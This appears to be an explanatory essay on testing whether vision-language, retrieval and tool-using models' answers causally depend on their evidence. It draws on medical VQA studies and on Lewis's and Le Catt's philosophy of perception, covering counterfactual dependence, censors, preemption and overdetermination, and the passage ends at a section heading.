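# Testing whether a model's outputs counterfactually depend on its inputs

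## What it takes to check that an answer came from the evidence

An AI model's output depends counterfactually on an input if a suitably different input would have changed the output. Suppose a doctor gives a model a chest X-ray and asks whether it shows fluid around the lungs. The model correctly answers "Yes", but it might have given the same answer whatever the X-ray showed.

At least four things could have produced that "Yes". One is the image, since fluid whitens the lower part of the lung field and the model may have detected this. Another is the wording of the question. People tend to ask about things that are there, and data sets reflect this. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020) report in *Counterfactual VQA* that "yes" was the right answer to nearly 90% of questions beginning "Do you see a" in an early data set of questions about photographs. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually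 See?* (2026) describes the medical version, in which a model learns that certain phrasings in chest X-ray data almost always go with "yes".

The model may also be relying on base rates. In the same photograph data set, "tennis" was the right answer to about 40% of the questions about sport, so a model could do fairly well on those questions without seeing any picture. Finally, the model may have memorised the answer, because benchmark questions and answers circulate on the web and this pair could have been in the training data.

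A model's prior is what it would answer from its training and the wording of the question, without the evidence. Having a prior is not a defect in itself. Niu and colleagues separate a harmful part (bananas are yellow, whatever the picture shows) from a useful part (a question that starts with "what color" calls for a color). But when the prior gives the right answer, nobody can tell that answer from one the model read from the film. A model may also recognise a film it has memorised and reproduce the label that came with it, in which case the answer depends on the image but not on the fluid.

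### How evidence reaches a model

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes its three usual parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, a projector converts these into the format that the language model uses for words, and the language model generates the reply. Engineers call the converted vectors visual tokens, after text tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The language model receives the visual tokens and the question's tokens as a single sequence. According to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), the only difference from ordinary language modelling is that some of the tokens come from an image. This design does not guarantee that the reply depends on the visual tokens.

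A retrieval system searches a collection of documents and passes the top results to a language model together with the question. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) used a typical one in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They split Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens, retrieved 30 passages per question with a keyword search, reordered these with a ranking model, and put the top five into the prompt. The language model can therefore draw its answer from the five passages or from what it learned in training.

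A tool-using agent is a language model that can request actions, such as a database query or a web search, which ordinary software then carries out. In the set-up Anthropic documents for its Claude models, the developer's application runs the operation and sends the output back in its next request to the model. Claude receives a description of the tool and the returned result, but not the code behind the tool. If the application sent back a made-up result in the right format, the model could judge whether it was real only from its content.

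In all three systems, the evidence is a stretch of tokens that a tester can change without changing anything else.

### Four questions about one answer

People often run four questions together when they ask whether an answer is "based on" the evidence:

1. Correctness: is the output true?
2. Support: does the evidence bear the output out?
3. Production: did the evidence produce the output?
4. Dependence: would the output have been different had the evidence been different?

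The "Yes" about the X-ray is correct, and the film supports it, because a radiologist can point to the fluid. Neither fact establishes that the "Yes" came from the film. Researchers who study citations call this kind of support corroborative attribution. It depends only on the evidence and the sentence, so, as *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) points out, the same sources would still support the output if another model had produced it. Contributive attribution, the subject of *ContextCite* (2024), identifies the sources that caused the model to generate the statement.

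A passage can cause a model to make a statement that the passage doesn't support, for example when the model misreads it. A passage can also support a statement that it didn't cause, as when a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a passage that happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues describe this second case as being right for the wrong reason.

An output is grounded if the evidence it is said to rest on produced it. An experiment that changes the evidence measures whether the output depends on it, which is usually, but not always, a good guide to whether the evidence produced the output. Suppose a model is asked whether an X-ray shows fluid, and the prompt also contains a referral note that mentions fluid. The model might get its "Yes" from the X-ray, but would have relied on the note if the X-ray had been clear. Swapping in a clear X-ray would then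 leave the answer unchanged, even though the original X-ray produced it.

Dependence doesn't guarantee correctness either. If a model answered "No" to every film with fluid and "Yes" to every film without it, its answers would depend entirely on the fluid and always be wrong.

### Why the usual evidence falls short

Accuracy is the usual evidence that a model uses its input. But as Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) explain in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, a model that answers from the finding named in the question gives the same answer as a model that uses the image, as long as nobody varies the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, found such a case, a medical model that answered "Yes" whatever radiograph it received.

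A balanced test set helps somewhat. If testers ask the same question about equal numbers of films with and without fluid, a model that ignores the films scores 50%, and a clearly higher score means that the films have some influence. But the score doesn't show which answers the films influenced, or which part of the film mattered. Image classifiers, for example, have scored well by recognising the hospital a scan came from. Gurram and colleagues compared nine commercial models that were correct on 82.9% to 88.8% of images with a lesion, a spread of less than six points. When the researchers erased the lesions, the same models still reported them on 41.1% to 61.6% of the images. Some of those reports may be justified, since specialists who checked 36 of the erased images still found the lesion in 16. Even so, the rate of such reports varied by some 20 points between models, and the accuracy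 figures didn't show this.

High confidence doesn't show that a model's answer came from the evidence. In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models medical yes/no questions and measured the probability each model gave to its preferred answer. The average was 0.871 with the right image and 0.901 with an unrelated medical image.

An attention map shows how much weight a model's attention mechanism gave to each patch of an image, but a heavily weighted patch may have little effect on the answer. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested this by greying out the patches of a chest X-ray one at a time and recording how far the model's preference for its answer fell. In the medical model MedGemma-4B, the rank correlation between a patch's attention and its effect on the answer was −0.098 on one collection of X-rays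 and 0.061 on another. Both figures are close to zero, which suggests that the maps carried almost no information about which patches mattered, rather than that attention avoided the important ones. LLaVA-RAD had a higher correlation, 0.137, but its answers were the same without the X-ray 99.1% of the time, so the image had hardly any influence for attention to track.

Other attention maps have better support. The model in *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) lost 47.3 points of accuracy on a visual search benchmark when the researchers masked the regions with the most attention, but only 6.1 points when they masked the same number of regions at random. This is good evidence that the map marks what the model uses, but the map alone could not have shown it, because it would have looked the same if the two losses had been equal. A model can also attend to the right place and still answer from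 its prior. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention fell on the relevant details in pictures of flags, car logos and three-legged animals, but that its answers were often wrong.

One could also ask the model what it used. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) did this with ten models in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* and then checked the replies. In one task, the models named a film's genres from a plot summary and a poster, and stated which answer each input alone would have supported. The researchers then ran the models on each input alone. According to the models' replies, the plot summary alone was enough to determine the answer and the poster alone was not in 48.8% of cases. In the single-input runs, this was true in 25.5% of cases.

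The models were even worse at predicting the effect of evidence they had not yet received. When Javadov and colleagues restored a missing input in the film task, a median of 70.1% of answers changed, but the models' median prediction was no more than 9.6% in any of the four tasks. Part of the gap came from a cue in the prompt that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Without that cue, the median prediction of two retested models on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. Across all the reworded prompts, actual changes still outnumbered predicted ones in 52 of 64 comparisons. A model's account of itself therefore needs to be tested against its behaviour.

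### The basic test

The remaining option is to change the evidence and see what happens to the answer. In an intervention, a tester changes one thing and holds the rest of the set-up fixed. Comparing the answers on films that show fluid with the answers on films that don't is not an intervention, because the two groups may also differ in their patients, machines and hospitals.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the standard measure of what an intervention does. Call the input X and the output Y. The total effect of setting X to x, and not to a reference value x*, on the chance of getting the output y is

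$$TE = P(Y_x = y) - P(Y_{x^*} = y)$$

where $Y_x$ stands for the output when somebody sets the input to x from outside. In the X-ray case, x is a film with fluid, x* is the same film without it, and y is "Yes". The effect is "total" because it counts every route from input to output. Pearl's example is a drug that gives patients a headache, for which they take aspirin, which then has its own effect on the disease. The total effect of the drug includes whatever the aspirin does. Likewise, if a model first writes a description of the film and then answers from the description, the total effect includes that route.

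The test itself takes five steps:

1. Fix the question, the instructions and the model's settings.
2. Choose an alternative input, and write down the output that it should yield.
3. Run the model on the original and on the alternative.
4. Compare the two outputs with each other and with the expected one.
5. Repeat the comparison with a change that should make no difference, and subtract the result.

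Choosing the alternative input takes the most judgement. Replacing the film with a blank image tests whether the answer depends on having a film at all. Replacing it with a film that differs only in the fluid tests whether the answer depends on the fluid. The model that had memorised the film and its label would probably pass the first test and fail this one. The expected output matters because a change of answer alone is weak evidence that a model is responding to the fluid, since it might switch from "Yes" to "No" at any change to the image.

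The control condition in step 5 is a matched run without the change being tested, and it shows how often the output changes anyway. Gurram and colleagues needed one because a model might react to the traces their software leaves when it paints over a lesion. For each erased lesion, they made a second image in which the same software filled an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. Their score is the share of erased images on which the model no longer reported the finding, minus the same share for the control images. A model that always answers "Yes" scores zero, and so does a model that answers "No" whenever it detects editing.

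In an invented example, a model answers "Yes" on 90 of 100 films with fluid, on 40 after a tester erases the fluid, and on 82 after an equal edit elsewhere. The total effect of the erasure is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. The editing alone accounts for 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08 of that, which leaves 0.42 for the fluid. Because these are averages, changes in opposite directions cancel. If an edit turned ten answers from "Yes" to "No" and ten others from "No" to "Yes", the total effect would be zero, so testers should also count changes case by case to detect all twenty.

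## Seeing as counterfactual dependence: Lewis's account

Philosophers of perception described something like the basic test decades before vision-language models existed. They wanted to know what separates a person who sees a clock from one whose experience only happens to match it. They were writing about human sight, so applying their answer to a model's output is an analogy they did not propose.

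### Grice's clock and Strawson's brain

Grice (1961), in *The Causal Theory of Perception*, argued that seeing a clock on a shelf requires more than having a clock there in your field of view and its looking to you as if one is there. In his example, an expert stimulates a person's cortex so that it looks to them as if there is a clock on the shelf, where a real clock happens to stand. When someone moves the clock or takes it away, the person's impression stays the same. Grice thought we would say that the person had not seen the clock, because it played no part in producing the impression.

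In another of his examples, a man looks towards a pillar, but a mirror in between shows him a similar pillar elsewhere. He sees the reflected pillar. The hidden pillar matches his impression just as well but plays no part in producing it.

Grice concluded that a person sees an object only if the object is among the causes of their impression. But the sun and the person's own eyes are also among the causes, and the person doesn't see those. H. H. Price had proposed a test to exclude such causes, on the grounds that a change in the sun would alter all of a person's visual impressions, while a change in a perceived object alters only some. Grice replied with a case in which several objects are each lit on a dark night by their own hidden torch. Tampering with one torch changes how only one object looks, so the torch passes Price's test, yet nobody sees it. Grice ultimately explained the right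 kind of causing by example, as the kind involved when you look at your hand in good light, and left specialists to fill in the rest. *Objects, Seeing, and Object-Seeing* credits him with settling which of two identical pillars a person sees, but objects that he left the question of what seeing is to empirical science.

P. F. Strawson, who also defended a causal theory, gave two awkward examples in which a thing causes an experience that matches it but isn't perceived. In one, someone hallucinates at random and seems to see a brain floating in the air. By chance it looks just like their own brain, which is producing the hallucination. The other example was about hearing, but in a visual version, memory shapes a hallucination so that a scene from long ago appears again. According to Hyman's *The Evidence of our Senses*, Strawson held that only impressions that are in a certain sense dependable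 count as perceptions. He later added that when I take myself to perceive a thing, I implicitly think that without it I would not even have seemed to perceive it.

### Matches by luck

The philosopher David Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, started from the definition that someone sees if and only if the scene before their eyes causes a visual experience that matches it. An experience matches the scene to the extent that its content, roughly whatever the experience would lead almost anyone to believe, is correct. It doesn't have to resemble the scene as a scale model resembles a building. Strawson's examples are not counterexamples to this definition, because neither a brain inside a skull nor a scene from years ago is part of the scene before anyone's eyes.

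Lewis then gave three cases that do count against it. He called them veridical hallucinations because the scene causes a matching experience, but the match is only luck.

In the case of the Brain Before the Eyes, someone has taken the person's brain out of the skull and placed it in front of their eyes, with its nerves and blood vessels stretched but intact. The brain still hallucinates at random, and happens to produce the image of a brain just like itself. The cause of the hallucination is now part of the scene before the eyes, so restricting the definition to causes in that scene no longer excludes the hallucination.

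In the Wizard case, the scene consists mostly of a wizard casting a spell. The spell makes the onlooker hallucinate at random, and the hallucination happens to match the scene. Nobody can attribute this case to the odd position of a brain, since the cause is an ordinary part of the outside world.

In the Light Meter case, a blind person has electrodes in their brain and a light meter on their head. When the average brightness of the scene passes a threshold, the meter switches on the electrodes, which always produce an experience of one particular sort of landscape. By chance, the person is facing a landscape of that sort. Unlike in the other two cases, the experience partly depends on the scene, because the electrodes would be off in the dark. So not just any dependence on the scene is enough for seeing.

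### Why neither the usual process nor a long record is what matters

The problem may be that these causes take the wrong route. In ordinary sight, light travels from the scene to the retina and signals travel on to the brain, but a wizard's spell doesn't work this way. Grice and others, according to Lewis, proposed that seeing requires this standard process. Lewis rejects the proposal because it would exclude people who plainly see. In the Minority, a few people turn out to have visual systems that work on different principles from everyone else's, perhaps digital rather than analogue. Nobody would conclude that they had been blind all along. In the Prosthetic Eye, much of the biology is replaced by a miniature television camera and a computer, which drives electrodes in the brain so that the wearer's experience matches the scene.

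A defender could stretch "standard process" to cover both. Lewis replies that we would know which processes to include only because we already knew which ones let people see. He admits that some prosthetic eyes seem more convincing than others. An implanted computer seems better than one linked by radio, and a device that works uniformly seems better than one that handles different inputs in quite different ways. But he suspects that we prefer these devices only because they are more like natural eyes, which shouldn't matter once the standard process is gone. The same reasoning applies to models. A vision encoder is nothing like an optic nerve, but that alone isn't evidence for or against the claim that an output came from the image.

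Lewis also denies that the problem with veridical hallucinations is that they are one-offs. Someone could have a long run of hallucinations that match the scene, and however improbable the run, each match would still be luck. And genuine sight can be momentary. In the Deathbed Cure, God gives a blind man a moment of normal sight just before he dies. In the Loose Wire, a prosthetic eye has a wire that is usually disconnected, so the wearer mostly experiences meaningless splotches. Whenever the wire touches its contact, the eye works perfectly and the wearer sees, whether that happens often or only once.

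A good record is still evidence, because thousands of matches across varied scenes would be so improbable by luck that we would look for another explanation. In a model, that explanation may be the prior.

Lewis thought that appealing to a record was almost right, because it matters whether the match is isolated or belongs to a range of matches. But the range has to consist of what would have happened on this occasion if other scenes had been before the eyes. Nobody can return a person to the same moment and show them something else, though the basic test comes close to doing this with a model.

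### The condition

It would be too much to demand that any scene whatever produce a perfect match, since ordinary human sight falls short of that. Lewis asks instead for a large class of alternative scenes that might have been before the person's eyes. The class divides into many subclasses, with every scene in exactly one of them, and two requirements hold:

1. Match: each scene in the class would cause an experience that closely matches it.
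2. Discrimination: two scenes from different subclasses would cause different experiences.

In symbols, let $S$ be the class, $S_1, \dots, S_n$ its subclasses, and $E(s)$ the experience that scene $s$ would cause. Then

$$E(s) \text{ closely matches } s \quad \text{for every } s \in S$$

$$E(s) \neq E(t) \quad \text{whenever } s \in S_i,\ t \in S_j,\ i \neq j$$

The Light Meter fails on match, because every bright scene would produce the same landscape, and nearly every bright scene looks like something else.

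Match doesn't guarantee discrimination, because experiences with very little content can fit different scenes without differing from each other. All pitch-dark scenes look alike, for example, and what little the experience conveys is correct every time. Lewis adds the discrimination requirement because he takes seeing to be a capacity to discriminate.

A person can also discriminate between scenes without having visual experience that matches them. Lewis mentions someone whose experience is systematically wrong but who has learned to work out the scene from it. He finds it unclear whether such a person sees. For this and similar reasons, he claims only that his condition is sufficient for seeing, not that it is necessary.

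An invented example shows how a model can meet one of the two requirements without meeting the other. A tester asks four models to describe the fluid in four chest X-rays: one with fluid on the left only, one on the right only, one on both sides and one on neither side.

| Model's answers, in that order | Correct answers | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| left only, left only, left only, left only | 1 of 4 | 1 |
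| "This is a chest X-ray", four times | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| right only, both, neither, left only | 0 of 4 | 4 |
| left only, right only, both, neither | 4 of 4 | 4 |

Only the last model meets both requirements. The third model's answers carry as much information about the films, but only someone who knows the code can extract it.

The condition can be met to different degrees, depending on how large the class is, how many subclasses it has and how close the match is. Lewis accepts that this leaves no sharp line between seeing and veridical hallucination, and he expects borderline cases such as partial blindness or a crude prosthetic eye. A model might detect fluid only on clear frontal films from one hospital and report only whether fluid is present, in which case its class of inputs is small and has just two subclasses. Describing how far the model's dependence extends is more informative than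 deciding whether it "really sees".

Lewis's condition also doesn't specify which differences a person must be able to discriminate. He requires only that there be plenty of them and treats the rest as an empirical question. *Objects, Seeing, and Object-Seeing* describes a well-camouflaged moth on the bark of a tree. The moth is responsible for part of the visual impression, so on Grice's theory the onlooker sees it, yet in a clear sense they don't. That onlooker could have excellent eyesight and easily meet Lewis's condition. Similarly, a model that can tell thousands of images apart may still be unable to tell a film with fluid from the same film without it.

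A single failure also doesn't show that a person can't see. In the Laser Beam, someone sees normally, but a powerful laser pointed into their eyes would have blinded them at once, without even a moment of matching experience. In the Hypnotic Suggestion, a man who must do business with Martians can't stand the sight of them, so a hypnotist makes every Martian look to him like a nice black cat. When no Martians are around, he sees perfectly well. Both cases are compatible with the condition, because the class of alternatives must be large but needn't include everything, as long as the actual scene isn't one of the failures.

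Suppose this man is looking at a real black cat. A tester who swapped the cat for a Martian would get the same report, "a black cat", and might wrongly conclude that he hadn't seen the cat. Swapping the cat for a dog, a chair or an empty room would correct the mistake, because his report would change. A tester who never tried a Martian would fail to discover that he can't tell one from a black cat.

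### When scene and experience share a cause

Some true counterfactuals don't describe what causes what. If the barometer had read lower this morning, it would probably have rained, but only because a lower reading would have meant lower air pressure. Pushing the needle down by hand wouldn't have brought rain. Lewis calls this reasoning backtracking, because it goes from a different effect back to the different cause that must have produced it.

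Lewis's example of backtracking in perception is the Screen. Someone is hallucinating at random, and the state of their brain at each moment determines what they will hallucinate a few seconds later. A fast computer monitors the brain, predicts the next hallucination and lights up a screen before the person's eyes to match it. The person's experience therefore matches the screen, and in the backtracking sense, it would still have matched if the screen had shown something else. But the earlier brain state causes both, and the screen has no influence on the experience, so the person does not see.

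Both of Lewis's requirements appear to hold if an observer only watches the screen and the experience together. The probability of a match, given that the screen shows any particular picture $s$, is 1. But if a technician intervenes, in Pearl's sense, by overriding the computer and putting $s$ on the screen, the experience $E_s$ is whatever the brain was already going to produce, and it is the same for every $s$. Lewis concludes that seeing requires the experience to depend causally on the scene, and that a lawlike correspondence between the two isn't enough.

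### Do ordinary people agree?

Grice and Lewis both relied on their own judgements about when someone sees. Roberts, Allen and Schmidtke (2016), in *Folk Intuitions about the Causal Theory of Perception*, checked whether people without philosophical training share those judgements. They surveyed 140 people and excluded seven with training in philosophy and 65 who got a comprehension question wrong. The remaining 68, nearly all students, read six short cases and rated from 1 to 10 how much they agreed with a statement such as "You see the actual snake".

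In two of the cases, something blocked the person's view of the object. A mirror hid Grice's pillar, and a virtual reality headset hid a dog in front of the person while showing a similar dog behind them. Mean agreement was 2.1 for the pillar and 2.4 for the dog, as the causal theory predicts. In two other cases the view was clear, but a scientist produced the look of a clock by stimulating the person's brain, or a drug produced the look of a snake. Mean agreement was 4.4 for the clock and 4.7 for the snake, and participants were divided. For the snake, 22% chose 1 and 21% chose 10. Mean agreement for an ordinary tomato in plain view was 9.4.

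Roberts and colleagues conclude that people firmly believe that seeing an object requires an unblocked view, but only some believe that the object must cause the experience. Their study also bears on counterfactual dependence, because the dog and clock cases explicitly stated that the experience would have been the same without the object, while the pillar and snake cases did not. This difference in wording did not significantly affect the ratings. Participants may have inferred the lack of dependence when it wasn't stated, or they may not have thought it important, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

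These results weaken the claim that causation is part of what everyone means by "see", though the sample was small and came from one university. They matter less for testing models, because a doctor who relies on a model's "Yes" needs to know whether the model would have answered "No" if the film had been clear, however most people use the word "see".

### Making a difference and producing an effect

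Another objection accepts that seeing requires causation but disputes the kind. *Perception as Controlled Hallucination* distinguishes causes that make a difference to an effect, which is how Lewis understands causation, from causes that physically produce it, for instance by transferring energy, and argues that perception requires production. Its main example is predictive processing, a theory on which higher stages of the visual system predict the scene and lower stages send back a signal only when a prediction is wrong. When the prediction is right, the experience still depends on the scene, because a different scene would have triggered a correction. But since no signal was sent back, the object didn't produce the experience, so the paper classes it as a veridical hallucination.

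An engineer could build a model along these lines, with one component that drafts an answer from the question alone and another that overrides it only when the image contradicts the draft. Changing the image would reveal strong dependence, even though the original answer came entirely from the prior. An input can also produce an output that doesn't counterfactually depend on it. In Lewis's case of the Censor, the scene produces the experience, but a standby mechanism would have supplied the same experience whatever the scene.

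### What the condition asks of a test

A model that asks for an image when it has none, and answers "There is fluid on the left" whenever it gets one, is a software version of the Light Meter. Its answer depends on whether an image is present, not on what the image shows. If the film does show fluid on the left, the answer is correct, and removing the film changes it, so a tester who only removed the film would wrongly conclude that the model had read it. A film of healthy lungs would expose the mistake, because the model would still answer "There is fluid on the left."

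McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, discusses a similar case from Christopher Peacocke. A man who has taken a hallucinogen is standing among redwoods, and their scent gives him a vivid image of redwoods that happens to match his surroundings exactly. McDonnell points out that the arrangement of the trees was irrelevant, since many other arrangements, or even a synthetic scent, would have given him the same image. He proposes looking for the cause that is proportional to the effect, meaning specific enough to produce it but no more specific than necessary, which in this case is the scent. A tester can look for the proportional cause of a model's output by making larger and larger changes to the input. If the model still outputs "There is fluid on the left" when given a film with fluid on the right, then a healthy film, then an X-ray of a knee and finally a photograph of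 a dog, the output probably depends on nothing more specific than the presence of an image.

A single alternative is rarely enough to establish dependence. A model that guesses "Yes" or "No" at random has a one-in-four chance of being right about both a film with fluid and a film without. Its chance of being right about ten films is $1/2^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. The form of the question also matters, because a yes/no question can sort films into at most two subclasses, however good the model is, while a question about the side and amount of fluid can sort them into many.

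Each alternative input needs its own expected answer because of the match requirement. If swapping the film changes the model's answer from "fluid on the left" to "fluid on the right", but the new film shows clear lungs, the model has reacted to the swap but misread the new film. Some measures for input swaps score match and discrimination together.

The alternatives must also break any correlation produced by a common cause, as the technician at the screen did. A patient's illness whitens the X-ray and also leads a doctor to write "suspected fluid" in the referral note. A model that reads only the note will give answers that differ from patient to patient and mostly fit the X-rays. Testing more patients or swapping complete records between patients won't reveal the problem, because the X-ray and note still agree. The tester has to change the X-ray and leave the note as it is.

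## Backup causes and dependence step by step

Changing the X-ray while keeping the referral note the same separates the two sources. The result can still mislead if the note is a backup that the model would have used only if the X-ray had been clear. Lewis discussed an extreme case of this kind, and philosophers still disagree about it.

### The Censor

In the Censor case, a person's eye works perfectly, and the scene causes a matching experience in the normal way. But a censor, which may be outside the person or a mechanism in their own brain, stands by to make sure that the person has exactly this experience and no other. The censor does nothing as long as the scene produces that experience. If the scene had been different, the censor would have stepped in and caused the same experience by other means.

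Lewis argues that this person does not see:

1. Someone whose experience matches the scene sees only if the experience depends on the scene in a suitable pattern.
2. With the censor standing by, any other scene would have led to the same experience.
3. So the experience does not depend on the scene at all, and the match is luck.
4. So the person does not see.

The obvious objection is that the censor never does anything. Without it, this would be a clear case of sight, and if the scene had been different while the censor stayed idle, the experience would have changed to match.

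Lewis replies that we may not hold the censor's idleness fixed in that comparison. The censor is idle only because the scene is what it is, so its idleness is part of how the experience comes about. He also rejects a general rule of holding such absences fixed, because ordinary vision may involve many of them. His example is the exclusive-or gate, a circuit element that gives a signal when exactly one of its two inputs does. Every signal from such a gate is partly due to the absence of a second input. For Lewis, the deciding fact is that the censor's potential victim has no capacity to discriminate by sight.

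### The reply in "Censored Vision"

Le Catt (1982), in *Censored Vision*, calls Lewis's verdict simply wrong and reports that the great majority of people he consulted agree, but gives no figures. Lewis wrote the paper himself under the name of his cat, Bruce. Retraction Watch's *After 35 years, philosophy journal corrects article…by a cat* reports that the journal eventually published a notice to end the joke. Lewis had left a clue in the index to the volume of his papers that includes *Events*, which lists "LeCatt, Bruce" against a page on whether stroking Bruce makes him purr.

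The reply is to break the process into steps. A chain runs from the scene $S_0$ through an intermediate stage $I_0$, such as a pattern of activity in the optic nerve, to the experience $E_0$. At the monitoring point, a signal $M_0$ branches off and keeps the censor idle. The intervention point, where the censor would cut the chain if it acted, comes later, after $I_0$.

If the scene had been $S_1$, the intermediate stage would have been $I_1$, and a different signal would have reached the censor. The censor would then have cut the chain at the intervention point and supplied $E_0$.

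Now suppose that the scene is still $S_0$ but that $I_1$ somehow occurs in place of $I_0$. Le Catt keeps everything as it actually was until a divergence point just before the intermediate stage. By then $M_0$ has already branched off, so the censor is not triggered and the chain continues to $E_1$. It would be backtracking to argue that $I_1$ would have needed a different scene, which would have triggered the censor.

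| | Scene | Signal to censor | Intermediate stage | Censor | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | $S_0$ | $M_0$ | $I_0$ | idle | $E_0$ |
| Different scene | $S_1$ | $M_1$ | $I_1$ | acts | $E_0$ |
| Different intermediate stage only | $S_0$ | $M_0$ | $I_1$ | idle | $E_1$ |

The intermediate stage depends on the scene, and the experience depends on the intermediate stage, but the experience does not depend on the scene. Le Catt calls this stepwise dependence. In his corrected proposal, a person whose experience matches the scene sees it if and only if the scene causes the experience as part of a suitable pattern of plain or stepwise dependence. The Wizard and the Light Meter still count as hallucinations, because they have neither pattern.

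Le Catt accepts that getting $I_1$ without $S_1$ might require breaking the laws of nature. With software, a tester only needs to be able to overwrite an intermediate state. For example, a system might write a description of an X-ray and answer from the description, with a fallback that checks the film and answers from the referral note if the film looks clear. Swapping in a clear film changes the description, but the fallback still produces "Yes". If the tester edits the description but not the film, the fallback isn't triggered and the answer becomes "No". If the fallback checked the description instead, this edit would trigger it, and the tester would have to intervene at a later stage.

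### Where stepwise dependence gives out

With more censors, dependence has to be traced through more steps. If two censors watch the chain at different points, the experience may depend only on a second intermediate stage, which depends on the first, which depends on the scene. Le Catt allows any finite number of steps. With infinitely many censors, there might be another censor after every stage, so the experience might not depend on any stage. He declines to judge this case, or cases of instantaneous action at a distance, because he doesn't trust anyone's intuitions about them.

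A censor built into the mechanism is a more practical worry. Le Catt's method needs a gap between the monitoring point and the intervention point, which a separate censor can be expected to leave. He admits that if the censor and the mechanism are integrated, neither intuition nor his proposal gives a clear answer. A trained model may well be integrated in this way, since training doesn't require it to keep "read the film" and "fall back on the note" in separate parts.

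Testing dependence step by step can also count too many things as causes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeats a well-known example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved the hiker's life. Le Catt's matching requirement helps here, because the steps must link different scenes to the experiences that fit them. The hiker's steps link "no boulder" to "no ducking" and then, with the real boulder still rolling, to death, which doesn't fit a scene without a boulder.

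Mueller also reports a result from Joseph Halpern that dependence at each of two steps guarantees overall dependence if every causal path from the first variable to the last passes through the middle one, and the first can bring about every state of the middle one. The Censor violates the path condition because the signal to the censor bypasses the intermediate stage. A tester who finds stepwise dependence without overall dependence therefore has reason to look for a second path.

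In a 1986 postscript, reprinted in *Vision and Mind* (Noe and Thompson, 2002), Lewis agrees that stepwise dependence explains why people are inclined to say that the censored person sees, but he still insists that "the essential feature of seeing is altogether missing". He concedes that stepwise dependence might separate better cases from worse ones when censorship is only partial and some plain dependence remains.

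For a model, the two verdicts are useful for different practical questions. A doctor who wants to know whether a "Yes" reliably depends on the film should side with Lewis, because a model with a complete fallback would have answered "Yes" to any film. An auditor who wants to know what produced this particular "Yes" needs something like Le Catt's test.

### Two documents with the same answer

The backup can also be an object rather than a mechanism. In a chapter of the same collection, Paul Snowdon describes a man looking at a coin with an identical coin directly behind it. The man sees the front coin, even though removing it would not change how things look to him. This situation is common in retrieval systems, because several documents often state the same fact.

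In preemption, one cause produces an effect that a waiting backup would otherwise have produced. In overdetermination, as the term is used here, two or more sources are each enough for the same output and all contribute to it. Usage of the term varies. According to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), the standard sense of overdetermination covers any causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to. The paper adds that the boundary with preemption depends on which theory of causation one adopts, since the theory determines what counts as a cause. In its example, Jane and Julie both poison Bob.

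Suppose a model receives documents A and B, each of which gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened. The model answers "1932". It gives the same answer with A alone and with B alone, but with neither it replies that it doesn't know. Let $v$ be 1 if the model answers "1932" and 0 if it doesn't:

$$v(\{A,B\}) = v(\{A\}) = v(\{B\}) = 1, \qquad v(\varnothing) = 0$$

Removing only A or only B gives an effect of $1 - 1 = 0$, so a tester who stopped there would conclude that neither document mattered. Removing both gives an effect of 1.

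Testing every subset therefore shows that the answer depends on the pair and that either document is enough, but not which document the model used. The results are the same whether the model reads A and consults B only if A lacks the answer, does the reverse, or combines both. Averaging over the order in which the documents are added doesn't identify the document used either. A document contributes 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so each averages a half, even if the model never read B when it had both.

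To find out which document the model used, the tester has to record what the backup, B, contributed in the original run, hold that contribution fixed, and then remove A.

| Intervention | Model reads A, with B as backup | Model reads B, with A as backup | Model combines A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 1932 | 1932 | 1932 |
| Remove B | 1932 | 1932 | 1932 |
| Remove both | no answer | no answer | no answer |
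| Remove A, hold B's contribution fixed | no answer | 1932 | 1932 |
| Remove B, hold A's contribution fixed | 1932 | no answer | 1932 |

The last two rows distinguish the models that the first three rows can't. In the first model, B originally contributed nothing, so removing A while holding B's contribution at nothing eliminates the answer. In the third, B had already contributed enough by itself, so the answer remains. Lewis rejected this comparison for the Censor, and his objection still has force, because the result describes what the model would do in a state it would not enter by itself. The result is evidence about how the model produced the original answer, not about how it would respond to other documents.

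Both methods have practical problems. Removing every possible subset of five documents means testing $2^5 = 32$ subsets, but with thirty documents there are more than a billion. Removing documents in pairs requires fewer tests, but it misses the dependence if three of them contain the answer. Memory can act as another backup, since a model that learned the date in training will still answer "1932" with no documents. Asking about an invented bridge avoids that problem. Holding a contribution fixed is easy in a pipeline with separate steps, but in a single neural network it requires access to the internal activations.

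Sometimes the backup runs to completion but arrives too late, which philosophers call late preemption. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits it first. If her rock had vanished at any point in its flight, Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, so looking at intermediate stages doesn't help unless the exact timing counts as part of the effect. The same thing happens when an agent sends one query to two databases and uses the first reply. A log of which reply it used would be more informative than removing either reply.

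Mueller argues that the same blind spot affects research on the internals of neural networks, where a backup component can take over when a tester removes another, and it can arise in written reasoning when two steps each lead to the answer.

### Does seeing need production?

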